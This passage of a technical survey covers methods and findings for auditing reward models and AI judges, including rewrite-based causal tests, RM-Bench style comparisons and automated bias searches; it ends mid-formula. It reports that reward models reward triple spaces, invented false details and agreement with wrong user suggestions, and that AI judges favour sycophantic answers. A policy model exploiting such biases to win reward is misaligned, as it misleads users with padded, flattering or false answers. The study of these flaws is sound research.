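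RATE's assumptions allow a property's effect on reward to depend on the prompt, but averaging over prompts can hide this. For example, a reward model might prefer lists only for how-to questions. Estimating the effect separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this preference.

### The rewriter's own manner

A rewriter also leaves its own style on a text. In *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), several language models repeatedly paraphrased texts by different authors. ChatGPT shifted every author's style towards its own, and Google's PaLM 2 did the same to a lesser degree. A rewrite therefore differs from the original in apparent provenance as well as in the intended property.

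Answer A to the jacket question opens with Model M's "Let's unpack this." An auditor asks another model to remove the bold type, and the model also drops the opening. The provenance evaluator's score falls from 1 to 0, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the evaluator rewards bold type. If the rewriter then restores the bold type, it has no reason to restore Model M's opening. Both rewrites therefore score 0, and comparing them shows no effect of bold type.

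Rewriting both sides reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One version has been through the rewriter once and the other twice, so the second may have more of the rewriter's style. Suppose the extra pass adds d to the score. If a response started with the property, the version rewritten twice has it, so the estimate is too high by d. If the response started without it, the estimate is too low by d. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but not in the ATT or the ATU. An auditor can check for this error by rewriting a third time. The first and third rewrites should either both have the property or both lack it, so a consistent difference in their scores would show that extra passes affect the score.

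Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits. They also instruct the rewriters not to correct mistakes or make improvements unless the change requires it. They define a pair as two rewrites of the same response, but to save money they mostly used the original as the version without the property, since few originals had it. Most of their pairs therefore compare an original with a rewrite, and habits that the three rewriters share could still affect the results. They accept that they cannot guarantee that the property is completely isolated.

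### Control rewrites

Another safeguard is to measure what rewriting does when it isn't meant to change the property. The auditor makes one copy with the property changed and another, the matched control, with the property left alone. Subtracting the control's change from the first copy's change removes the original from the calculation:

[r(changed) − r(original)] − [r(control) − r(original)] = r(changed) − r(control)

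Like RATE, this method compares two texts by the same rewriter, but each has been rewritten only once. The control still has to involve a similar amount of editing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists twelve prompts for general rewriting, and its plain request to rephrase a text could serve as a control. Others would not suit every test. For example, a request for concise text is a poor control in a test of length, and a request for formal text is a poor control in a test of tone.

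Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, apply the same subtraction to the reward model's internal representation of each response, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the score. For verbosity and emojis, they subtract the change caused by a control rewrite from the change caused by the intended one. For formatting and confidence, they use rewrites in both directions. They also train a separate artefact term to capture whatever the rewrites have in common, so that the terms for length or confidence do not absorb it.

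Their results only moderately support including the artefact term. They used the representations to correct biases in five reward models, and including the term raised the average gain in accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. But one reward model did better on all three without it. Some of what the rewrites have in common may also be part of a real effect, for example if most of them make a response more fluent and the reward model scores fluent responses higher.

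### Checking that the property changed and the meaning did not

A rewrite can fail to make the intended change. Wang and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 17 properties was present before and after rewriting. For most properties, the model found the property in more than 95 per cent of the rewrites. The weakest result was for long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, which it found in 77 per cent of the rewrites and 30 per cent of the originals. Rewriting therefore raised the share by only about 47 points, so the average difference in score could be about half the true effect.

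They also showed a model a few pairs and had it guess the property, and its guess was nearly always right. This check is useful because a model that saw a general improvement in quality would name that instead. Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for having no unnecessary changes, but it was also one of the three rewriters, so it was partly scoring its own rewrites.

Changes in meaning are easier to miss. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of rewrites meant to preserve substance. One starts from the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and adds that there is roughly 80–90 per cent confidence in this figure. Nothing in the user's question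 supports that confidence level, so the rewrite adds a claim as well as a cautious tone.

Auditors often ask an AI judge whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, but the judge may be unreliable too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested four judges on 80 passages, each with one deliberate change such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all". The judges saw the change in the original passage and in a version where a language model had reworded everything else. In a third condition, they saw the reworded version with a checklist for comparing claims, qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causes. The table gives the share of changed passages that each judge wrongly approved.

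| Judge | Change alone | Change within a rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A judge that catches a change in isolation can therefore miss it in a full rewrite, which is what it has to check in an audit. In one case, DeepSeek described a "minor" shift from "often" to "always" and still approved the rewrite. The checklist helped every judge, but Kaliutau did not test how often it led them to reject good paraphrases. The only harmless change tested was an added heading, which GLM rejected about one time in ten when using the checklist. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other ways, since a review found possible changes in 20 of 24 rewrites. Kaliutau recommends that auditors plant known changes of this kind to measure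 how many their own check misses.

Human review can catch some of the remaining errors. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a judge decides whether each rewrite is still based on the original, and a person who sees both texts and the judge's reasons can overrule that decision. The review focuses on finding rewrites that the judge wrongly accepted.

### A procedure for an audit

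1. Choose one kind of task and one property, and write down whether that property should affect the score. Decide whether to measure the effect on responses that have the property, on those that lack it, or on both.
2. Collect roughly equal numbers of responses with and without the property, and leave out any to which it does not apply.
3. Use a fixed rule to make the change if one will do. Otherwise, write an instruction that says what may change and forbids new or missing facts. Try it on about 20 responses, read the results, revise the instruction and then keep it fixed.
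4. Rewrite each response to the opposite value and back again. Repeat this with a rewriter from another provider, and make a matched control for at least a sample.
5. Check that each rewrite changed the property. Compare its claims, numbers and hedges with the original's using a checklist, and plant some errors to see how many the check misses. Have a person read a sample of the rewrites that passed.
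6. If either rewrite of a response fails, drop the pair and report how many were dropped for each direction. Responses that are hard to rewrite may differ from the rest.
7. Score the remaining versions and calculate the naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates, with margins of error. A large gap between the last two means that the rewriter changed something else that the evaluator cares about.
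8. Compare the length, number of facts and spelling of the versions with and without the property. If the versions with more polish also contain more facts, revise the instruction and run the test again before attributing the difference in score to polish.

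## What tests of form and correctness have found

An auditor can use rewrites to build a crossed test, which varies correctness and polish independently, as the four answers to the jacket question did. The auditor can then measure how strongly an evaluator responds to correctness and to polish.

Two accuracies are enough. Let a be how often the evaluator picks the correct answer when only the correct answer has polish, and let b be how often it does so when only the wrong answer has polish. Then:

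- share of choices that follow correctness = (a + b) / 2
- share of choices that follow polish = (a + 100% − b) / 2

If an evaluator responds only to correctness, a and b are both 100 per cent, so it follows correctness every time and polish half the time. If it responds only to polish, a is 100 per cent and b is zero, so it follows polish every time and correctness half the time.

### RM-Bench's grid of styles

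*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to more than 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench mostly avoids this by using GPT-4o for both. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For harmful requests, however, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, so provenance still varies with correctness.

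In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which made it incorrect, scored 4.47, only 0.01 lower. Adding an empty closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

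Every answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
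| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is easy when the correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one, and hard when it is less elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

In 2024 the overall leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones. The last figure is this one model's average over the four subject areas, although the paper's abstract presents it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Thirteen of the top 20 reward models scored below 50 per cent on hard comparisons. The leader scored only 28.4 per cent on hard comparisons in maths and 30.7 in code. Its normal score shows that it could often recognise a correct answer, but it often chose a wrong answer with a more elaborate style.

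### Scores since 2024

Later reward models have done much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of open reward models from the same developers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the developers selected 26 million preference pairs for the series from a pool of 40 million. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas above to the easy and hard scores.

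| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Follows correctness | Follows style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 68% | 71% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69% | 62% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 63% | 44% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 73% | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 81% | 61% |
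| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92% | 55% |

In the last column, 50 per cent would mean that style made no difference on balance. SOLAR falls below that because it did better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one. The two Qwen3 models score nearly the same on easy comparisons, but the larger one scores 15 points higher on hard ones. The starting model matters too, since the two 8-billion-parameter models from 2025 differ by 16 points on hard comparisons.

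More recent comparisons give similar overall figures. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 92.8 per cent over the whole benchmark. Skill-RM's evaluator averages 91.5 per cent with Qwen3.5-27B but only 84.2 per cent with the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

Low hard scores still occur, however. *Patterning in Practice* reports that a new reward model trained on an older public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, scored 42.4 per cent on hard comparisons. Giving some training pairs more weight than others raised the hard score by 14.2 points and lowered the easy score by 14.0. By the formulas above, the share of choices that followed correctness stayed at 65 per cent, while the share that followed style fell from 73 to about 58 per cent. The reward model had become less sensitive to style but no better at recognising correct answers, which the hard score alone would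 not have shown.

High accuracy can also hide a preference for style. A reward model that is right in 92 per cent of these comparisons makes so few mistakes that it can follow style in at most 58 per cent of them. It may still add points for Markdown in every answer that uses it, but add more for correctness in these comparisons. The points for Markdown could decide the outcome when neither answer contains an error.

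### Content that changed with the style

RM-Bench's styles differ in content as well as form. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, which cut the average correct answer in chat from 351 tokens to 40. An answer that short must leave out most of what the longer one says. A reward model that prefers the detailed version may therefore be partly rewarding the extra information, although that would not justify choosing a wrong answer.

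To make the plain-text versions, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing anything else, but the correct answers in the safety set fell from 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols can hardly account for so large a drop, so GPT-4o probably cut some content too. Answers matched for style can also differ in length. In chat, the wrong answers are about 16 per cent longer than the correct ones in both detailed styles, which would slightly lower the normal score of a reward model that favours length.

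Scoring qualities separately does not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores each response for correctness and, separately, for verbosity. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety set. In maths and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

There is some evidence that RM-Bench scores predict the results of training. When researchers trained policies with four reward models, the policies whose reward models did better on hard chat comparisons relied less on length and Markdown for their ratings. Across other tasks, the correlation between a reward model's score and its policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). This correlation is suggestive at best, because it comes from only four reward models and the researchers used hard scores for some tasks and normal scores for others.

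### A length bias that changed direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness using school maths problems, whose correct solutions can be short or long. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words by adding explanation and context. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at either length.

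| Reward model | Picks the correct solution at about 171 words | Picks it at about 477 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7 per cent reflects a preference for long answers. All four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which the developers had curated to discourage a preference for verbosity. Three of the four come from the same series, though, so the group is weak evidence about newer reward models in general.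 *Rufus-Air* added its length penalty to one of the three, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which apparently penalised verbose answers already.

Fein and colleagues lengthened the correct solutions but not the wrong ones, so the test is only partly crossed. A small model that triples the length of a solution may also introduce mistakes or muddle the explanation, so some of the fall could be warranted. Lengthening the wrong solutions as well would help to show how much of the fall was due to length.

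The same reward models appear to favour length in other tests. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tend to rise with response length (rank correlation 0.27). The model also does better on RM-Bench when the correct answer is the more elaborate one. One possible explanation is that longer responses in those benchmarks usually contain more information, while Fein and colleagues' long solutions mostly spell out the same reasoning at greater length. A reward model that rewarded information and penalised padding would produce all three results. But the tests also differ in subject and formatting, and none varied padding and information separately.

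### Hedged answers and agreement with the user

In another test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers from four sets of questions. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the versions in this order:

confident and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ confident and wrong

A reward model can therefore prefer a confident correct answer to a hedged correct one without making a mistake, but it is wrong to rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. All five models made that error often enough to lower their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. They also generally preferred the confident version when both answers were wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose the hedged version of a wrong answer at most 10 per cent of the time on each of the four sets.

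A further test added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the end of an answer and checked whether the label the reward model scored highest matched the model's own success on the question. The rank correlation between the two was 0.35 for the best of the five models and about zero for DeBERTa. Training on such scores would do little to teach a policy to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

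Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user. Agreement belongs to content because it changes which answer the response gives, but an evaluator can reward it instead of correctness. They kept only the questions that a reward model had answered correctly on its own, then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. Ideally, the reward model would always favour a correct suggestion and never a wrong one.

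| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer has a hedge, in points | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.1 | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 31% | 89% |

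DeBERTa was close to guessing before the hedge and had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss from hedging is not a sign of quality. Its agreement figures are also hard to interpret. It agreed with correct suggestions only 60 per cent of the time, although it had chosen all of those answers without a suggestion. A reward model that is nearly guessing gets some questions right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt can reverse those choices. The newer models are more accurate, so their agreement with wrong suggestions is better evidence that the user's opinion affects the score.

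Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and hedging biases, but not the bias towards agreement, with a simple change to a reward model's internal representations. They also found that rewards varied slightly with how closely a response resembled particular models' writing.

### Where evaluators and people disagree

Many prompts have no correct answer, so studies of form on them need another standard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three human raters. It covered length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote them twice, following RATE, to produce pairs in which one version had more of the feature. The study tested four reward models, all trained on the older Skywork dataset, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7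 Sonnet).

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice differs from that of the human majority. Suppose the human majority prefers the version with a list in 50 of 100 pairs, and a reward model prefers it only in the other 50. Both have a skew of 50 per cent, but miscalibration is 100 per cent because they disagree about every pair.

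A large skew is not necessarily a fault. The evaluators preferred the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, the largest skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Overall, they chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority in around 40 per cent of individual pairs.

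Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent across the five features. Some of that is noise in the human verdicts, since three raters can easily split two to one. Comparing the figure with how often one group of raters disagrees with another would help show how much. Noise is a less likely explanation for the results on jargon and vagueness, because random errors in the human verdicts would push miscalibration towards 50 per cent but not above it.

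The AI judges had a somewhat different pattern. They differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The reward models may therefore have turned mild patterns in the data into stronger preferences. One reason may be that jargon often appears alongside knowledge of the subject in ordinary data, whereas the rewritten pairs are meant to separate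 the two.

But the rewrites don't always isolate the feature being tested. In the paper's example of length, the short response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds new facts (a recommendation of at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise daily), jargon ("cortisol") and a hedge (people "may" benefit). Making a response vaguer necessarily removes specific claims, so the vagueness test is partly a test of content.

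### Searching for biases that nobody listed

All these tests started from features that researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues instead used language models to propose the features. They define a bias with two figures. R(A) is the treatment effect of an attribute A on the reward, and J(A) is how often a stronger AI judge prefers the version with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. The attribute is a bias if:

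R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

The reward model in their main experiments was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model sees the answers and suggests attributes that might explain the scores. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages the model to look for faults in answers that the reward model actually liked.
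3. A rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, writes variations on them and tests again.

Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, remained after five rounds, further checks and a manual review. Wang and colleagues then tested them on new prompts with three rewriters. Ten passed a strict test of statistical significance for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven are unconfirmed but could still be true.

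The strangest finding came from prompts about politics. A chance typo in one of the sampled answers led the search to spelling and then to spacing.

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
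| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalised typos and repeated words but rewarded triple spaces, which make a response harder to read and add no information. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 points corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of winning. The figures in the table come from a few dozen prompts each, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may not mean much. A search that tested only the initial suggestions would probably have missed the bias towards triple spaces, because typos lowered the reward. Wang and colleagues found more biases with repeated rounds than by testing the same number of suggestions at once, but they ran each version of the search only once.

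For questions about plausible events that never happened, the search also suggested that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one example, the original answer says that it cannot provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute that they wrote themselves, including specific, subtly false details about the event. Those details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of 0.51. A 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93 per cent chance of winning, but the judge preferred the responses with false details only 15.6 per cent of the time.

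Invented details are content, so here the reward model was rewarding false claims. The same model scored 86.5 per cent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, so a good score there doesn't show that a model will ignore triple spaces. The factual errors it tests concern subjects that a language model may know about. A reward model cannot know about a made-up event, and specific details may simply make an answer look well informed.

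The search can also miss features. Wang and colleagues tested it by adding artificial biases to a reward model, such as a bonus for bulleted lists. The model that suggests attributes could identify a relevant one even when the scores were very noisy, but it did best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute. It can't identify a feature that never appears in the samples, although later rounds may reach one by variation, as they did with triple spaces.

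### Can the reference judge be trusted?

The definition depends on the judge, and AI judges have form biases of their own. If the judge penalizes something harmless that the reward model rewards, the search will wrongly report it as a bias. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard it.

Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge should not matter much if the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They print examples so that readers can check that the rewrites are worse, and they manually removed candidates that people would not find undesirable. This is a good answer to the worry about false alarms, at least for triple spaces and invented quotations, but it is less convincing for some of the other candidates. For example, some readers might find it considerate when one rewrite responds to a question about a conspiracy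 theory by suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress.

The reply doesn't address biases that the judge shares with the reward model, because the search has already discarded those attributes and neither the examples nor the manual review can include them. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern. Their AI judges preferred sycophantic responses far more often than people did, so a search that relied on one of those judges would tend to discard sycophancy. They didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may do better. Having people rate a sample of the attributes that the reward model rewards, including some that the judge also prefers, would show how many biases the search loses in this way.

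### Learning to explain a reward model's choices

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, begins its search without a reference judge. Given two responses that a reward model has scored, a language model called the explainer suggests behaviours that might account for the difference in score. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes as an explanation if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

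Requiring both changes helps guard against off-target changes. A rewriter that tidied every response it touched would tend to raise the score both when adding a behaviour and when removing one, so the explanation would fail the second test.

He and colleagues use the results to train the explainer to favour explanations like those that passed. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the explainer, this raised the share of explanations passing both tests from 32 to 48 per cent for one reward model, from 27 to 41 per cent for another, and from 38 to 43 per cent for a third. For GPT-4o without this training, the share was 35 to 38 per cent. The trained explainer can suggest explanations for a new pair without rewriting, but more than half of its suggestions still fail at least one test, so an auditor would need to test them before relying on them.

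The method finds both good and bad qualities that a reward model rewards. To find biases, He and colleagues select the behaviours that seem unrelated to the substance of a response. Someone therefore still has to judge what counts as substance, but at a later stage than in the search by Wang and colleagues.

### Biases that depend on the prompt

A bias that appears with one kind of prompt can be absent or reversed with another. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Across 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Triple spaces raised the reward mostly on conversational prompts that called for plain text, though not on all of them.

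The biases that Fein and colleagues measured also vary with the questions. One of their sets, PlausibleQA, consists of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

| Reward model and test | School maths | PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B agrees with a wrong suggestion | 76% | 27% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agrees with a wrong suggestion | 51% | 12% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer | 6% | 63% |

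AllenAI-Llama-8B nearly always scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged one in maths, but on PlausibleQA it usually scored the hedged one higher, as it should.

Reward models can also be biased in opposite directions. When a question listed several possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the four newer models generally did better if it came first. A correction for one reward model could therefore make another worse.

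Some of this variation may be appropriate. A reward model that favours lists only in how-to guides may be responding to what the user needs. Wang and colleagues measured how much reward the lists earned, but not how much the lists helped users.

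## Whether reward models respond to which model wrote the text

In the jacket example, the provenance evaluator gave a point for Model M's opening words. A real reward model has no such rule and doesn't receive the author's name as input, but ordinary preference training could teach it something similar. The language models that wrote a dataset's responses are called its generators. If raters prefer one generator's responses in most of the comparisons it appears in, and its writing is recognisable, a reward model can predict the raters' choices by identifying the generator.

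### How a reward model could learn provenance

Suppose that Model M beats Model N in 80 per cent of the training pairs. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. If it learns only to add 1.39 points to anything that reads like Model M, the Bradley–Terry formula gives M an 80 per cent chance in every pair, and the average loss falls to 0.50. Accuracy rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the reward model still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The added points don't help it choose between two responses from M, because both receive them. When it compares a response from M with one from a new model, it will favour M's even if the other is better.

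A reward model can respond to which model wrote a text only if the text reveals its source. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 100 language models to the same 500 prompts, so the topic could not reveal the generator. A separate language model with fixed weights processed each prompt and response. The researchers summarised its internal states across the response by their average and their drift from beginning to end, then trained a linear classifier to identify the generator from this summary.

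On new prompts, the classifier identified the right generator from a single response 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Given 100 responses from the same generator, it was right in 96.2 per cent of 500 decisions, and all 19 mistakes confused models from the same family.

A reward model also applies a linear layer to a language model's internal state, so it probably has access to much of this information. The 50.4 per cent figure is more relevant here because a reward model scores one response at a time. But it doesn't need to identify the exact generator, because telling a strong family from a weak one would already help to predict the winner. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of every generator, and Liu and colleagues found limits to how well it transferred to shortened responses and to mathematics without retraining. A reward model might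 also have this information and not use it.

### How much the generator predicts

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, measured how much a reward model could gain from the shortcut in benchmarks where people choose between video clips from different generators. They split each benchmark into five parts. For each pair of clips in one part, their predictor had no access to the clips and picked the generator that had won more often against the other in the remaining four parts. The table compares the predictor's accuracy with that of two video reward models.

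| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-2.0-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 63.3% |

An accuracy of 75 per cent on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge video. UnifiedReward beat the predictor by six points on GenAI-Bench, so it must have used more than the generators' usual results. The figures also depend on how unequal the generators are. In VideoGen-RewardBench, one generator won 16.8 per cent of its comparisons and another 80.9 per cent. The shortcut would be less accurate on a benchmark with more evenly matched generators.

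These results describe the labels. To see whether VideoReward had learned the shortcut, Li and colleagues compared each VBench-2.0 generator's win rate in human judgments with its win rate in VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people | Wins according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
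| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both generators that it had seen in training and underrated both that it had not. Its figure for CogVideo is close to the 44.8 per cent of comparisons that CogVideo won in VideoGen-RewardBench, so it may have carried over the old ranking. But Li and colleagues calculate that, with only four generators, this pattern of overrating and underrating would arise by chance one time in eight. VideoReward also ranked the four generators in the same order as people did. The comparison suggests that the shortcut exists but can't establish it.

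### Seen and unseen pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for the shortcut in reward models for text. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models from the same small Llama model, each on a different random subset. Every preference pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from that of the other five, so the researchers could compare the probability that reward models gave to the rater's choice with and without training on that pair. The first dataset, PRISM, contains responses from 21 models, which compete in the opening turn of each conversation. In the second, Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote every response.

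A second network then predicted these probabilities from properties of each pair, such as which models wrote the texts, how strong the rater's preference was, and how the texts differed in length and tone. The table gives the average size of each property's contribution to the predictions for PRISM. The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Property of the pair | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs |
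|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Strength of the rater's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |

When a generator they usually favoured had lost, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had seen and substantially worse on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associated each generator's style with the raters' preferences and memorised the exceptions.

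The shortcut would produce that result, but so would an imperfect judge of quality. If a strong generator usually gives the better answer, the pairs it loses may be harder to judge. The second network also had no measure of whether a response was correct. Its 84 text measures covered properties such as length, politeness, emotion, refusal and flattery, so generator identity could stand in for any difference in quality that they missed. The ranking of the properties also depends on the method. When each group of properties was used alone to predict the results for unseen pairs, the strength of the rater's preference explained 30 per cent of the variation and generator identity explained 12 per cent.

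Every response in Community Alignment has the same source, so generator identity could not help the reward models. They still chose the rater's preferred response in 69 per cent of its pairs, compared with 63 per cent in PRISM. The datasets differ in their raters and in how they record preferences, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the generators. But the accuracy on Community Alignment shows that a reward model can learn a good deal without using generator identity.

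Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causes, and recommend testing reward models on generators absent from training. People and the reward models ranked the generators similarly (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85), so it is difficult to tell whether a text scored highly because of which generator wrote it or because the text was good.

### Generators that score above their human rating

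Cases where reward models and people disagree about a generator are more informative. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, compared five reward models with the ratings that language models had earned from Chatbot Arena's voters. The ratings imply an expected win rate, P, for one language model against another. The reward model's scores for the two models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts imply another win rate, P̂. The mismatch between them is:

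|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

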